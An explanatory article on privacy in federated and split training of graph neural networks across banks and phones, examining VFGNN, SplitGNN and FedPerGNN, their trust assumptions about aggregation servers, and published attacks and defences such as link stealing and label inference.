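# Federated and split learning on graphs, and the problem of the trusted aggregation server

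## Graph neural networks, federated training and split training

A graph neural network (GNN) is a model for data made up of records and the links between them, such as bank accounts and the payments that connect them. For each record, it computes a vector, called an embedding, by repeatedly combining the vectors of the records linked to it. Banks use GNNs to look for fraud, shops use them to recommend goods, and drug companies use them to predict how a molecule will behave. Federated learning and split learning are two ways of training a model on data that several parties hold and will not pool. Both usually need a central server that someone has to run.

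The links between accounts cause most of the difficulty. GNNs are useful because an account that looks ordinary on its own may look quite different once an analyst knows which accounts pay into it. But a link is information about two people, and it is often more sensitive than anything in their separate records. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a GNN therefore raises more privacy concerns than an ordinary neural network, because the links need protection as well as the features, and a person's features can leak through their neighbours' embeddings.

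Links also run from one data holder to another. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Graph Learning*, describe banks that build anti-fraud models from their own registered customers' transactions, which makes the models work poorly for everyone else. Other banks hold the missing transactions, and the law may prevent them from sharing the data. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedGraph*, cite Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and India's rules for payment firms as barriers to moving private user data across borders.

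### One layer and two banks

A graph is a set of nodes together with a set of edges, each of which joins two nodes. Node $v$ carries a feature vector $x_v$, and $N(v)$ denotes its neighbours. A simple GNN starts from $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$ and computes, layer by layer,

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)}\,\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(l)}\right).$$

The sum and the fraction give the mean of the neighbours' vectors. The weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the numbers that training adjusts, and all nodes share it. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ is a fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Without it, extra layers would still bring in data from more distant nodes, but the embeddings could only be weighted sums of the original features. After the last layer, a predictor turns each embedding into an answer, such as the probability that an account is fraudulent.

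Practical designs differ in their details, but Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026) give the general pattern in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*. The network computes a message from each of a node's neighbours, combines the messages by a rule that ignores their order (a sum, a mean or a maximum), and updates the node's own vector with the result. The plain mean is enough to show where the difficulty arises.

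Suppose bank A holds accounts a1 and a2, with feature values 1 and 3, and bank B holds b1 and b2, with values 5 and 7. The edges a1–a2, a2–b1 and b1–b2 link the four accounts in a chain, and the middle edge connects the two banks.

| Account | Feature | Neighbour mean, whole graph | Neighbour mean, own bank only |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| a2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| b1 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| b2 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

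On the whole graph, a2 has neighbours a1 and b1, whose mean is 3. If bank A sees only its own accounts, a2 is left with one neighbour, a1, and the mean drops to 1. A second layer passes this error on to a1, even though a1 has never dealt with bank B. With a weight of 1 and positive numbers throughout, the second-layer value of a1 is 3 on the whole graph and 1 inside bank A. Each further layer reaches one step further, so a model with $L$ layers needs data from up to $L$ steps away.

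Bank B could help bank A get the correct mean. Bank A would then know that a2's two neighbours average 3 and that one of them, a1, has the value 1, so it could calculate b1's private feature as 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Averaging hides a value only when the receiver does not already know all the others. Bank A probably does know that the edge between a2 and b1 exists because, as Bourgerie and colleagues note, a holder usually knows which outside nodes its own nodes connect to, but not their features.

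### Federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning as a way to learn from the photographs and typing on people's phones without uploading that data. Its algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds.

1. The server picks a random group of participants and sends each one the current weights $w_t$.
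2. Each chosen participant $k$ starts from $w_t$ and trains on its own $n_k$ examples, often for several passes. It repeatedly computes the gradient, which gives the change in error for a small change in each weight, and moves the weights so as to reduce the error.
3. Each participant sends its new weights $w^k_{t+1}$ to the server.
4. The server computes the weighted average $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$, where $n$ is the number of examples in the whole group, and begins the next round.

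The common starting point in step 1 affects how well averaging works. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The averaged model performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it had a lower error on the full training set than either original model. Making several passes in step 2 reduces traffic. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a method that sends one gradient per round.

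The server receives each bank's updated weights separately. Suppose the model has a single weight, the server sends out 1.0, bank A returns 0.8 and bank B returns 1.4. Each bank has two accounts, so the server averages the two values equally to get a new weight of 1.1. No account has left either bank, but the server can calculate from the returned values that A's data lowered the weight by 0.2 and B's raised it by 0.4. A real model has thousands or millions of such differences. McMahan and colleagues observe that, for a model whose inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of a gradient show exactly which words the user has typed. An attack called GRAIN similarly rebuilds graph data from gradients.

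The authors acknowledged that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". They also noticed that step 4 does not depend on who sent which weights. The server needs only the weighted sum, so a family of protocols called secure aggregation can give it that sum without revealing any individual update.

### Split learning

In split learning, the parties divide the layers of a neural network between them. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) describes a setup in which a data holder keeps the first layers and a server keeps the rest. For an example $x$ with correct label $y$, the data holder computes the output of its last layer, $z = f_{\text{holder}}(x)$, and sends $z$ and $y$ to the server. The server runs the remaining layers to predict $\hat{y} = f_{\text{server}}(z)$ and computes the error $\ell$ between $\hat{y}$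 and $y$. It then adjusts its own weights and sends back the gradient at the cut, $\partial \ell / \partial z$, which the data holder uses to adjust its layers.

When there are several data holders, they train in turn, each starting with the first-layer weights from whoever trained last, which it fetches in encrypted form. Gupta and Raskar prove that this gives the same result as training on one machine, provided the initial weights and the order of the examples are the same. Federated averaging doesn't guarantee this, because its participants' weights diverge between averaging steps.

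Split learning also requires much less computing from the data holder. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, report an image-recognition test with 100 participants in which each needed 0.15 teraflops of computation, against 29.4 under federated learning. Split learning reduces traffic only in some cases. *TL++* (2026) states that its traffic per example is proportional to the size of $z$, whereas federated learning must send the whole model. But a participant sends $z$ for every example and the model only once a round. In another of Vepakomma and colleagues' comparisons, split learning took 6 gigabytes per participant with 100 participants, twice the figure for federated learning, and 1.2 gigabytes with 500, half the federated figure.

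In split learning, the server receives an intermediate vector for each record, and in the basic version it also receives the label. If the label is a diagnosis or a fraud flag, it may be the most sensitive item. Vepakomma and colleagues therefore describe a U-shaped version, in which the data holder keeps both the first and last layers of the network. The server runs the middle layers and, according to *LightSplit* (2026), receives only the intermediate vectors and their gradients.

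The early argument that those vectors reveal little was weak. Gupta and Raskar argued that a server trying to invert the data holder's layers would have to find their weights, and that a layer with $N$ outputs has at least $N!$ equivalent orderings. For 4,096 outputs, the search would outlast the universe. This estimate covers only one inefficient attack and doesn't limit what a server might learn by other means. Gupta and Raskar said that a rigorous analysis was beyond the scope of their paper. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020), a paper on inference attacks against split learning, attributes the claimed privacy solely to the fact that data holders send intermediate outputs instead of raw records. *SplitGuard* (2021) adds that the depth of the cut is crucial, and that data holders who want more privacy should compute more layers themselves, though this reduces the savings in computation that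 made the method attractive.

### Two kinds of aggregation

Federated averaging alone does not account for the edge a2–b1. If each bank trains only on its own accounts, bank A uses a neighbour mean of 1 instead of the true value of 3, and the server then averages weights that both banks fitted to wrong inputs.

"Aggregation" has two meanings here. Neighbour aggregation averages the vectors of a node's neighbours, and happens for every node in every layer of a GNN. Update aggregation happens once a round, when a server combines the participants' weights. If an edge connects nodes held by different participants, neighbour aggregation across that edge involves both organisations.

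Bourgerie and colleagues describe a general training scheme in which the server both averages the weights and passes node vectors between participants. Before each layer, every participant sends the server the current vectors of its nodes that have neighbours elsewhere, and requests the vectors of those outside neighbours. In the example, bank B uploads the vector of b1 and bank A downloads it so that it can compute the right mean for a2. In the scheme as written, the downloaded vectors come from the previous round, which avoids waiting. When the round ends, the server averages the weights and also stores the final embeddings of all nodes. Its operator therefore holds a vector for every account at both banks, as well as two sets of weights.

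The node features therefore need protection as well as the weights. The software library of Yao and colleagues encrypts the two in separate stages. For one of its algorithms, participants send encrypted node features before training starts, the server adds them up without decrypting them, and each participant decrypts the neighbour sums it needs. During training, the server adds encrypted weights in the same way. Encryption adds the most traffic in the stage before training, because feature tables are often far larger than the model. It also does not solve the problem of the known neighbour, since Bank A would still decrypt a sum of 6 for a2, subtract its own 1, and get b1's value.

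### How graph data come to be divided

In the easiest arrangement, each participant holds whole graphs. Zhang, Shen and colleagues give the example of drug companies, each with a confidential collection of molecules in which atoms are nodes and chemical bonds are edges. No edge connects one company's data to another's, so each company can perform neighbour aggregation locally, and federated averaging applies unchanged.

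The two banks illustrate a horizontal partition, in which participants hold different nodes with the same kinds of features, and some edges connect one participant's nodes to another's. The number of these edges tends to grow as the graph is split among more participants.

In a vertical partition, the participants hold different data about the same nodes. A bank and a shop may have the same customers, with the bank holding their balances and the shop their purchases, and perhaps only one of them holds any edges. They must first find out which customers they share, and protocols exist that reveal only this overlap. Zhang, Shen and colleagues criticise an early system for leaving the matching table with the server. Once the customers are matched, training resembles split learning with several data holders. Each computes a partial embedding from its own features and sends it to the party with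 the labels, which combines the embeddings, computes the error and returns a gradient to each. Vepakomma and colleagues sketch the same arrangement for a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory. Bourgerie and colleagues judge the exposure severe compared with horizontal training, because the participants continuously send embeddings derived from individual records.

In the most extreme case, each user holds a single node, typically on a phone, with its features and a list of its links. Zhang, Shen and colleagues observe that a GNN confined to one node reduces to an ordinary neural network because it has no neighbours' features to average. In a recommendation system, the phone also holds the edges from its owner to the items they have bought or rated, and many phones have items in common. But the link between two users who like the same film is stored on neither phone, so someone has to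 discover it.

### Who might misbehave

Security researchers specify the adversary when they state what a protocol protects. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. The server that subtracts 1.0 from 0.8 is honest-but-curious. So is a server that recovers edges from embeddings, an attack called link stealing. This attack can work because neighbour aggregation tends to make the embeddings of linked nodes similar.

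A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. A server could send different weights to different participants. In split learning, it could also return gradients that steer the data holder's layers towards outputs it can easily invert. This is called training hijacking, and *SplitGuard* is an attempt to detect it. Participants can also invent edges or send false features. Bourgerie and colleagues exclude malicious parties from their survey and judge current techniques for hiding graph data insufficient against them.

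Colluding parties pool what each has received. Suppose a server learns only that the two banks' weights sum to 2.2. It cannot tell what each bank contributed, but if bank B reveals that its own weight was 1.4, the server can work out that bank A's was 0.8. Many protocols therefore assume non-collusion, meaning that two named parties do not share information in this way. Mathematics cannot enforce this assumption, though contracts, competition or a regulator might.

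### Noise and secret shares

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from a result, however clever they are and whatever else they know. Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let $S$ and $S'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's data. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $U$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(S) \in U] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S') \in U] + \delta.$$

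A small $\varepsilon$ means the results look nearly the same with or without the change, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. In the usual setting, a collector gathers the raw data and adds noise before publishing anything, so participants must trust the collector. In local differential privacy, each participant adds noise before sending data. The same inequality must then hold for any two values one participant might have had.

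Suppose a participant answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether two accounts have a link, truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. Any answer is at most three times as likely under one truth as under the other, so $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$ and $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1. This works well for counting. If a share $p$ of the true answers is yes, about $1/4 + p/2$ of the reports will be yes, and the server can solve for $p$. But the same noise would ruin a graph built from the individual answers. A thousand accounts with ten links each have 5,000 links among roughly 500,000 pairs, and the noise would delete about 1,250 of those links and add more than 120,000 false ones.

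In a graph, "one person's data" can mean one edge, one node with all its edges, or everything a participant holds, and values of $\varepsilon$ for different units are not comparable. A person's data can also affect the values computed for other nodes. For example, if b2's feature rises from 7 to 9, the second-layer value of a2, at the other bank, rises from 4 to 4.5.

Secret sharing adds no noise and does not in itself reduce accuracy. For example, using remainders after division by 100, someone can share the number 5 among three parties by giving two of them random numbers, say 17 and 46, and giving the third a number that makes the total leave remainder 5. Here that number is 42, since 17 + 46 + 42 = 105. Any two parties together know nothing about the secret, because the remaining number could still make it anything from 0 to 99.

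The parties can also compute with such pieces. Suppose b1's value, 5, is split into 17, 46 and 42, and a1's value, 1, into 88, 9 and 4. Each party adds its two pieces and drops any hundreds, which gives 5, 55 and 46. These add up to 106, or 6 once the hundred is dropped, which is the sum needed for a2's neighbour mean. No party has seen either account's value. Multiplying two secrets takes extra messages between the parties, and a GNN needs many multiplications.

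### What participants trust a server to do

"Trusting the server" can mean at least four separate things. Participants may trust its operator not to look at what they send, not to collude with anyone else, to follow the protocol, and to stay available until training ends. An operator can deserve one kind of trust and not another. For example, a cloud company may have reliable machines but also a commercial interest in the data.

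The remedies do not correspond one-to-one with these four either. Local noise removes the need to trust the server not to look at the data, but the server can still compute the wrong average. Secret sharing replaces trust in one party's discretion with the assumption that not all the parties collude. In the simple form above, it also makes availability worse, because losing any one piece loses the number. Participants who exchange models directly, without a server, avoid a single point of failure but have to consider what their peers can see. Bourgerie and colleagues note that decentralised exchange spreads the exposure among participants rather than removing it.

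Banks have an older way to trace money laundering across institutions. According to Zhang, Shen and colleagues, they give lists of suspects to a trustworthy national institution and rely on it for the analysis. The banks place all four kinds of trust in that institution, and the researchers criticize the arrangement as inefficient.

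## VFGNN: one network split between data holders and a server

*Vertically Federated Graph Neural Network for Privacy-Preserving Node Classification* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for organizations that serve the same people, such as a bank and a payment company, to train a GNN together. They would give the central party much less than if they sent all their records to a national institution for training. In this system, VFGNN, the data holders keep the first layers of the network and the last one, and a server runs the hidden layers in between. Half of the team worked at Ant Group, the company behind the Chinese payment service Alipay.

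VFGNN is for vertical partitions. In the paper's example, three organisations hold different features of the same four people. Organisation A has the social links between them, while B and C have records of their payments. A also holds the labels that the model learns to predict.

### One pass through the network

A prediction takes four steps.

1. The holders jointly compute a first-layer vector $h_v^0$ for every node $v$, using all their features.
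2. Each holder runs neighbour aggregation over its own edges, scales the resulting vector to length 1, adds noise if the parties want it, and sends the vector to the server.
3. The server combines the holders' vectors for each node into one, runs the hidden layers, and sends the last hidden vector $z_v$ to the label holder.
4. The label holder applies the output layer, which gives a probability for each class, and computes the error.

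Gradients then travel back along the same route. The label holder updates the output layer and sends the server the gradient at $z_v$. The server updates the hidden layers and sends each holder the gradient for the vectors it supplied. Each holder updates its own aggregation weights, and the holders jointly update the first layer.

| Party | Keeps | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Each holder | Its features and edges, its aggregation weights, a share of the first-layer weights | First-layer vectors of all nodes, gradients from the server |
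| Label holder, in addition | Labels, output-layer weights | The last hidden vector of each node |
| Server | Hidden-layer weights | One vector per node from each holder, gradients from the label holder |

The server works on ordinary numbers because nonlinear functions are slow to compute on secret shares. Chen and colleagues assume that every party is honest-but-curious and that the server does not collude with any data holder.

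### The jointly computed first layer

The holders could each compute starting vectors from their own features, but Chen and colleagues argue that this would lose the relationships between one holder's features and another's. They use secret sharing instead. With two holders, the full feature vector $x$ and the weight matrix $W$ each exist as two random-looking pieces, $x = x_1 + x_2$ and $W = W_1 + W_2$, so that

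$$x^\top W = x_1^\top W_1 + x_1^\top W_2 + x_2^\top W_1 + x_2^\top W_2.$$

Holder 1 can compute the first product alone, and holder 2 can compute the last. The two middle products need a multiplication protocol in which the holders exchange masked numbers. Each holder adds up its pieces of the result and sends the total to the other, and both then reconstruct $h_v^0 = x^\top W$.

Every holder therefore sees the first-layer vector of every node unencrypted. Suppose the bank knows each customer's balance $b$, the payment company knows monthly spending $s$, and the layer has one output, $h = w_b b + w_s s$. The payment company knows $h$ and $s$, but it cannot simply subtract its own term, $w_s s$, because neither company knows the weights.

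But the company can work out the weights if it knows the balances of two customers, who might be its own employees. If one has a balance of 4, spending of 5 and an output of 23, and the other has a balance of 6, spending of 1 and an output of 15, the weights must be $w_b = 2$ and $w_s = 3$. A third customer with spending of 2 and an output of 20 must then have a balance of 7. Even if it knows no balances, the company can tell that two customers with equal spending and equal outputs have the same balance.

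With more features, this attack needs roughly as many known customers as there are features in total, and enough numbers in each vector to solve for the unknown features. Chen and colleagues used vectors of at most 128 numbers, and their main test graph has 1,433 features, so one round of training would not generally reveal every feature. A bank that contributes 20 features per customer would be much more exposed. The system's optional noise is added to what the holders send to the server, so it does not guarantee any limit on what they learn from each other.

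### Why each holder aggregates alone

Chen and colleagues have each data holder aggregate neighbours separately to protect the edges. If the holders aggregated jointly, someone who saw a node's vector after $k$ steps and again after $k+1$ steps could infer something about its neighbours. For example, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *SplitGNN* that if the vector does not change, the node probably has no neighbours.

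The separation loses information. Suppose a bank knows that Ann pays Bob, and a payment company knows that Bob pays Carl. Neither holder's aggregation can carry Carl's features through Bob to Ann. Splitting the edges randomly and equally between two holders loses half of all such two-step paths, and splitting them among four loses three quarters.

The server can only partly make up for this when it combines the holders' vectors. Chen and colleagues tried three rules. Concatenation puts the vectors end to end, which keeps everything but lengthens the server's input with each new holder. The mean gives all holders equal weight. The third rule, which they call regression, multiplies each holder's vector, entry by entry, by a learned weight vector and adds the results, so a holder with better data can count for more.

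### Accuracy and speed

The experiments used public graphs of scientific papers, in which edges are citations and labels are topics. Chen and colleagues split the features and edges equally between two simulated holders. The table gives the share of papers each model classified correctly, with VFGNN using the mean.

| Graph | Holder A alone | Holder B alone | VFGNN | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
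| Cora | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.809 | 0.815 |
| Pubmed | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.781 | 0.791 |
| Citeseer | 0.541 | 0.457 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| arXiv papers | 0.471 | 0.482 | 0.522 | 0.529 |

With two holders, VFGNN comes within about one percentage point of pooled training on all four graphs. On Cora, however, its accuracy falls to 0.774 with three holders and 0.733 with four, because each holder has fewer edges to aggregate over. Both figures are still well above the accuracy of one holder working alone when the data is split between two. The combination rules differ by at most 2.5 percentage points in these tests, and the tables give no measure of random variation, so the evidence for preferring one rule is weak.

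Chen and colleagues also built a version in which the data holders run the whole network on secret shares, without a server. On a local network, each pass through the data took 166.81 seconds, against 18.65 for VFGNN. Accuracy was 0.797, against 0.809 for VFGNN, because this version had to replace the nonlinear functions with polynomials. Chen and colleagues label this a test on Pubmed, but 0.809 is VFGNN's result on Cora, so it is unclear which graph they used. Later cryptographic systems such as *VIRGOS* (2025) are designed to reduce the communication this approach needs.

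### What the noise guarantees

In these VFGNN results, the server receives the holders' vectors without added noise. To add differential privacy, each holder limits its vectors to length 1 and adds Gaussian noise to every entry. With $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the standard deviation of the noise is about $4.34/\varepsilon$. For a vector of 32 numbers, the noise then has a typical length of about 6 at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 1.5 at $\varepsilon = 16$, compared with at most 1 for the vector itself.

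On Cora, accuracy was 0.510 at $\varepsilon = 4$, 0.781 at 16 and 0.804 at 64, using a correction that shrinks the noisy vectors to reduce their average error. At $\varepsilon = 4$, a holder would do better training alone, which gives 0.61. But the higher values guarantee very little privacy. At $\varepsilon = 16$, the definition of differential privacy allows a result to be almost nine million times more likely with one person's data than without it.

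Moreover, these values are for a single training iteration, and the server receives a new noisy vector for every node each time. It can combine them, much as someone can average repeated measurements. Chen and colleagues state that the total after $T$ iterations is

$$\varepsilon' = c\,q\sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the share of the data used in each iteration and $c$ is a constant they do not specify. Xu and colleagues say that VFGNN uses the full dataset every time, which makes $q = 1$. If $c$ is also 1, then 100 iterations at $\varepsilon = 4$ add up to 40. To keep the total at 4, each iteration would have to use 0.4, with ten times as much noise as in the test that gave an accuracy of 0.510. Chen and colleagues say they tried values from 1 upwards, but their table starts at 4.

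Another problem is that the noise is meant to hide a change to one entry in a holder's data, but one edge affects the vectors of many nodes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Privacy-preserving design of graph neural networks with applications to vertical federated learning* that if no node has more than $D$ neighbours and there are $L$ layers, adding or removing an edge can change up to $2(1 + D + \dots + D^{L-1})$ vectors. With at most 20 neighbours per node and two layers, that is up to 42 vectors.

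They then reran VFGNN with a limit on total $\varepsilon$ across training, in a setting where one party holds the graph and another holds the labels. Their baseline was a network that ignores edges, since there is little reason to build a private GNN that does worse.

| Data and measure | No edges | VFGNN, total ε = 4 | VFGNN, total ε = 16 | VFGNN, total ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products, accuracy | 61.1% | 26.9% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
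| Reddit posts, accuracy | 71.1% | 19.4% | 43.7% | 86.7% |
| Payment users, ranking score | 71.3 | 53.9 | 54.6 | 52.1 |

The ranking score is the chance, in per cent, that the model rates a risky user above a safe one, so random guessing scores 50. VFGNN beat the baseline only at $\varepsilon = 32$, and never on the payment data, which is closest to its intended use.

This comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, VESPER, though most of them also worked at Ant Group. VESPER adds noise in every layer rather than once at the end. Within a layer, removing an edge directly changes only two sums. VESPER can also ignore the edges of nodes with few neighbours, where the noise would outweigh the signal. At a total of $\varepsilon = 4$, it scored 73.6 on the payment data, against 80.1 for a GNN without noise. It kept about a quarter of the benefit of using the graph. Half the users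 in that dataset had no recorded links, which makes it a hard case.

### SplitGNN and encrypted vectors

SplitGNN, another Ant Group design, uses the same three-part division for graphs with several types of nodes and edges. Xu and colleagues object that VFGNN's holders send their vectors to the server unencrypted, and that the server sends out its last hidden layer unencrypted too. In SplitGNN, each holder computes its starting vectors alone, so holders do not see a joint first layer. The holders encrypt their vectors so that the server can combine them and decrypt only the combination.

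How much this hides from the server depends on how the holders' vectors are combined. Averaging two holders' vectors hides each one from a server that knows neither. Concatenation, which Xu and colleagues found generally gave the best accuracy, hides nothing, because the decrypted result contains every vector in full.

On the ACM graph, SplitGNN scored 0.898 with two participants, compared with 0.916 for pooled data and 0.73 for either participant alone. With eight participants, it scored 0.881. This drop is much smaller than VFGNN's on Cora, but a direct comparison is unreliable because the graphs and models differ.

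### A government as the server

Both designs depend on a server that does not collude. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption in one sentence, arguing that an authority such as a government could act as the server, or that a trusted execution environment could replace it. Xu and colleagues make the same argument in nearly the same words. Secure hardware would shift much of the trust from the server's operator to the chip's maker.

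Collusion between a data holder and the server would be very damaging in VFGNN. Any holder could give the server the first-layer vectors of all nodes. The server would then have both the input and the output of every other holder's neighbour aggregation, which is close to what separate aggregation was supposed to prevent. It would still have to estimate the aggregation weights, but it could test guesses about which nodes are linked.

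A public authority has some advantages as the server, because it does not compete with the banks for customers and courts or auditors can examine what it does. But a tax office or financial supervisor may have the legal power to demand a bank's records, and may already hold some of them. It could combine what it receives as the server with what it knows as a regulator, without any bank agreeing to collude. It may also be more interested than a cloud company in who pays whom.

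If the holders trusted the authority with their raw data, they could pool it there, train one ordinary GNN, and get the 0.815 of pooled training without any cryptography. So VFGNN is useful only if the holders trust the authority not to collude but cannot or will not show it their records. A law could create that situation, for instance by setting up an office to run the server and barring it from obtaining customer data elsewhere. Chen and colleagues don't name such an authority or say what rules it would need.

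### A server that steers the holders' layers

Even without collusion, a malicious server could hijack the holders' training through the gradients it sends them. *Unleashing the Tiger* introduced an attack of this kind that recovers private records. The server needs data of the same general type as the holder's, such as other photographs of faces, but it does not need to know the holder's network or the task.

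1. The server trains its own encoder, which turns its sample records into vectors, and a decoder that turns those vectors back into records.
2. It trains a third network, a discriminator, to distinguish its encoder's vectors from those the holder sends.
3. Instead of the gradient for the agreed task, it returns one that makes the holder's vectors harder to distinguish from its own.
4. Once the two kinds of vectors look alike, the server applies its decoder to the holder's vectors and obtains approximations of the private records.

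*Unleashing the Tiger* also covers the form of split learning in which the labels stay with the data holder. The attack still works there, because the gradient for the holder's first layers comes through the server. VFGNN has the same structure. It excludes the attack by assuming that the server follows the protocol, but no step of the protocol checks the gradients.

Differential privacy can fail against steering if the noise is added in the wrong place. *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning* (Gawron and Stubbings, 2022) tested the attack on a data holder that used a standard differentially private training algorithm. The attack still reconstructed data with low error at every $\varepsilon$ tested. Such an algorithm adds noise to the weight updates, but the holder still sends vectors computed from its raw records. VFGNN adds noise to the vectors themselves,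 so this result does not directly apply to it.

Many newer attacks work without breaking the protocol. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists twelve methods of reconstructing data from intermediate vectors, nine of which are passive. In one approach, according to *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025), the server guesses both the private record and the holder's weights, then adjusts the guesses until they fit what it has observed. In another, it trains an imitation of the holder's layers on similar data and learns to invert the imitation. An honest-but-curious server can run these passive attacks on its own machines, so the holders have no way to notice.

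Recent defences try to send the server less information. *LightSplit* multiplies each vector by a fixed random matrix that reduces, for example, 4,096 numbers to 128, and trains the holder's layers to give records of the same class similar vectors. The paper reports that this weakened leading reconstruction attacks up to sevenfold while keeping 97.3% of the original accuracy. It also states that the projection carries no formal privacy guarantee, and its threat model covers only an honest-but-curious server.

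*DiffusedSplitFed*, a defence for medical images published in November 2026, has similar limits. Its tests generously gave the attacker the true images along with the vectors from the first training round, but did not allow the attacker to interfere with training or adapt over several rounds. Both defences were designed for images. In a GNN, a node's vector also contains information about its neighbours, so hiding a record does not necessarily hide an edge.

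### Recovering edges from vectors

The simplest form of link stealing is to look for nodes with similar vectors. In the four-account example, averaging over the whole graph gave a1 and a2 the value 3, and b1 and b2 the value 5. Someone who guessed that accounts with equal values are linked would find two of the three edges.

*On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies the general form of this attack, which predicts an edge whenever the cosine similarity of two nodes' vectors exceeds a threshold. The attacker doesn't need the features or the model's weights. Wu, Fang and colleagues name vertical federated learning as a setting where this attack is a realistic threat. VFGNN's server receives the vectors the attack requires, separately for each holder.

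They measured how often a linked pair of nodes scores higher than an unlinked pair. For a trained two-layer GNN, the figure was 97.8% on Cora, 99.0% on Citeseer and 89.2% on Pubmed. Before training, with random weights, it was above 99% on all three, so a server could tell linked pairs from unlinked ones well using only the vectors from the first iteration. The features alone gave only 80.3% on Cora.

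The attack is less precise than these figures may suggest. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes and only 5,429 edges, so a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unlinked pairs would produce nearly seven false edges for each real one. Still, narrowing millions of possible links to tens of thousands is valuable to anyone who can check them against other data.

The attack's success depends heavily on how dense the graph is. Wu, Fang and colleagues proved that in large random graphs where each node has few neighbours, the attack can find every edge with a false-alarm rate that shrinks towards zero as the graph grows, provided the vectors are long enough. They also proved that the attack makes substantial errors in dense graphs made up of a few groups, because members of a group resemble each other whether or not they are directly linked. Payment networks are usually sparse, which makes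 them more vulnerable.

Adding noise during aggregation reduced the attack's score on Cora to below 60% with vectors of more than 1,024 numbers, while the GNN kept an accuracy above 0.7. But training could enlarge the weights until the signal exceeded the noise, so there is no meaningful formal guarantee, and a stronger attack might do better.

### Recovering labels from gradients

Labels can leak through the gradients that the label holder sends to the server. In VFGNN, this gradient is $W_L^\top(p - y)$, where $W_L$ holds the output weights, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $y$ a vector with a 1 at the correct class. Early in training, the predictions are much the same for all nodes, so the gradient depends almost entirely on the label. Without noise, the server could sort the training nodes into classes even though it never receives a label.

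The other holders can attempt something similar with the gradients they get from the server. *Label Inference Attacks against Node-level Vertical Federated GNNs* (Arazzi, Krcek and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such attack, called BlindSage. The attacking holder builds a stand-in for the part of the network it cannot see and guesses a label for each node. It then adjusts both the stand-in and the labels to bring the gradient they produce closer to the real one. If the holder does not know how many classes there are, it estimates the number by clustering its own vectors.

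BlindSage recovered 100% of the labels on Cora when the attacker knew the design of the hidden part, and 93% when the attacker knew neither the design nor the number of classes. On a much larger graph of Reddit posts with 41 classes, it recovered 28% to 32%. Arazzi and colleagues report results for the best of several learning rates, which a real attacker would find harder to choose without correct labels to check against. In their setup the server held the labels. In VFGNN one of the data holders keeps them, but the gradients that reach the other holders still depend on them.

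The attack leaves no trace, because the holder can follow the protocol, save the gradients, and analyse them after training ends. Arazzi and colleagues tested well-known defences and found that those that stopped BlindSage also severely reduced the GNN's accuracy. They noticed that the attack becomes less effective when the gradients suddenly change sign, and they suggest making the gradients vary more often as a defence, but their results are preliminary.

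## FedPerGNN: recommendations that need two servers which do not collude

VFGNN connects a few organisations that each hold records on many people, whereas in a film recommender each phone may hold only one person's ratings. In *FedGNN*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to train a GNN on such ratings without collecting them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) revised it as FedPerGNN in *A federated graph neural network framework for privacy-preserving personalization*. Both versions use two servers, neither of which is supposed to receive enough information to reveal what a person has watched.

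The graph links each user to the films they have rated. Other users who rated the same films are that user's neighbours, and their tastes help predict what the user will like. The user's phone has no record of who these neighbours are, so the system has to find them.

| Party | Keeps | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Its owner's ratings and embedding | Averaged gradients, neighbours' embeddings |
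| Learning server | The private key | Noisy gradients, and users' embeddings once training ends |
| Matching server | No data of its own | Encrypted film numbers, users' embeddings |

### Decoys and noise

Training works like federated averaging, except that the phones send gradients instead of new weights. In each round of the 2021 experiments, 128 phones sent the learning server the gradient of the squared error in their predicted ratings.

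Only the films that the phone's owner has rated get a non-zero gradient, so an unprotected upload would show the server every film they have rated. An earlier system, FedMF, encrypts the gradients. But Wu and colleagues point out that to hide which films someone has rated, a phone using FedMF would have to store the embeddings of the entire catalogue and upload them every round.

A FedPerGNN phone picks 1,000 films that its owner has not rated as decoys and makes up gradients for them, with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. In the smallest of three MovieLens datasets, which are public collections of film ratings, the average user has rated 106 of 1,682 films. That user's upload would cover about 1,106 films, of which the user has rated roughly one in ten. The server would also learn that the user had rated none of the other 576.

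The phone needs to keep the same decoys in every upload. If it uploaded gradients for all its owner's films three times and drew new decoys each time, few decoys would appear in all three uploads. In the largest MovieLens dataset, which has 10,677 films, there would be only about nine, alongside the average user's 143 real films.

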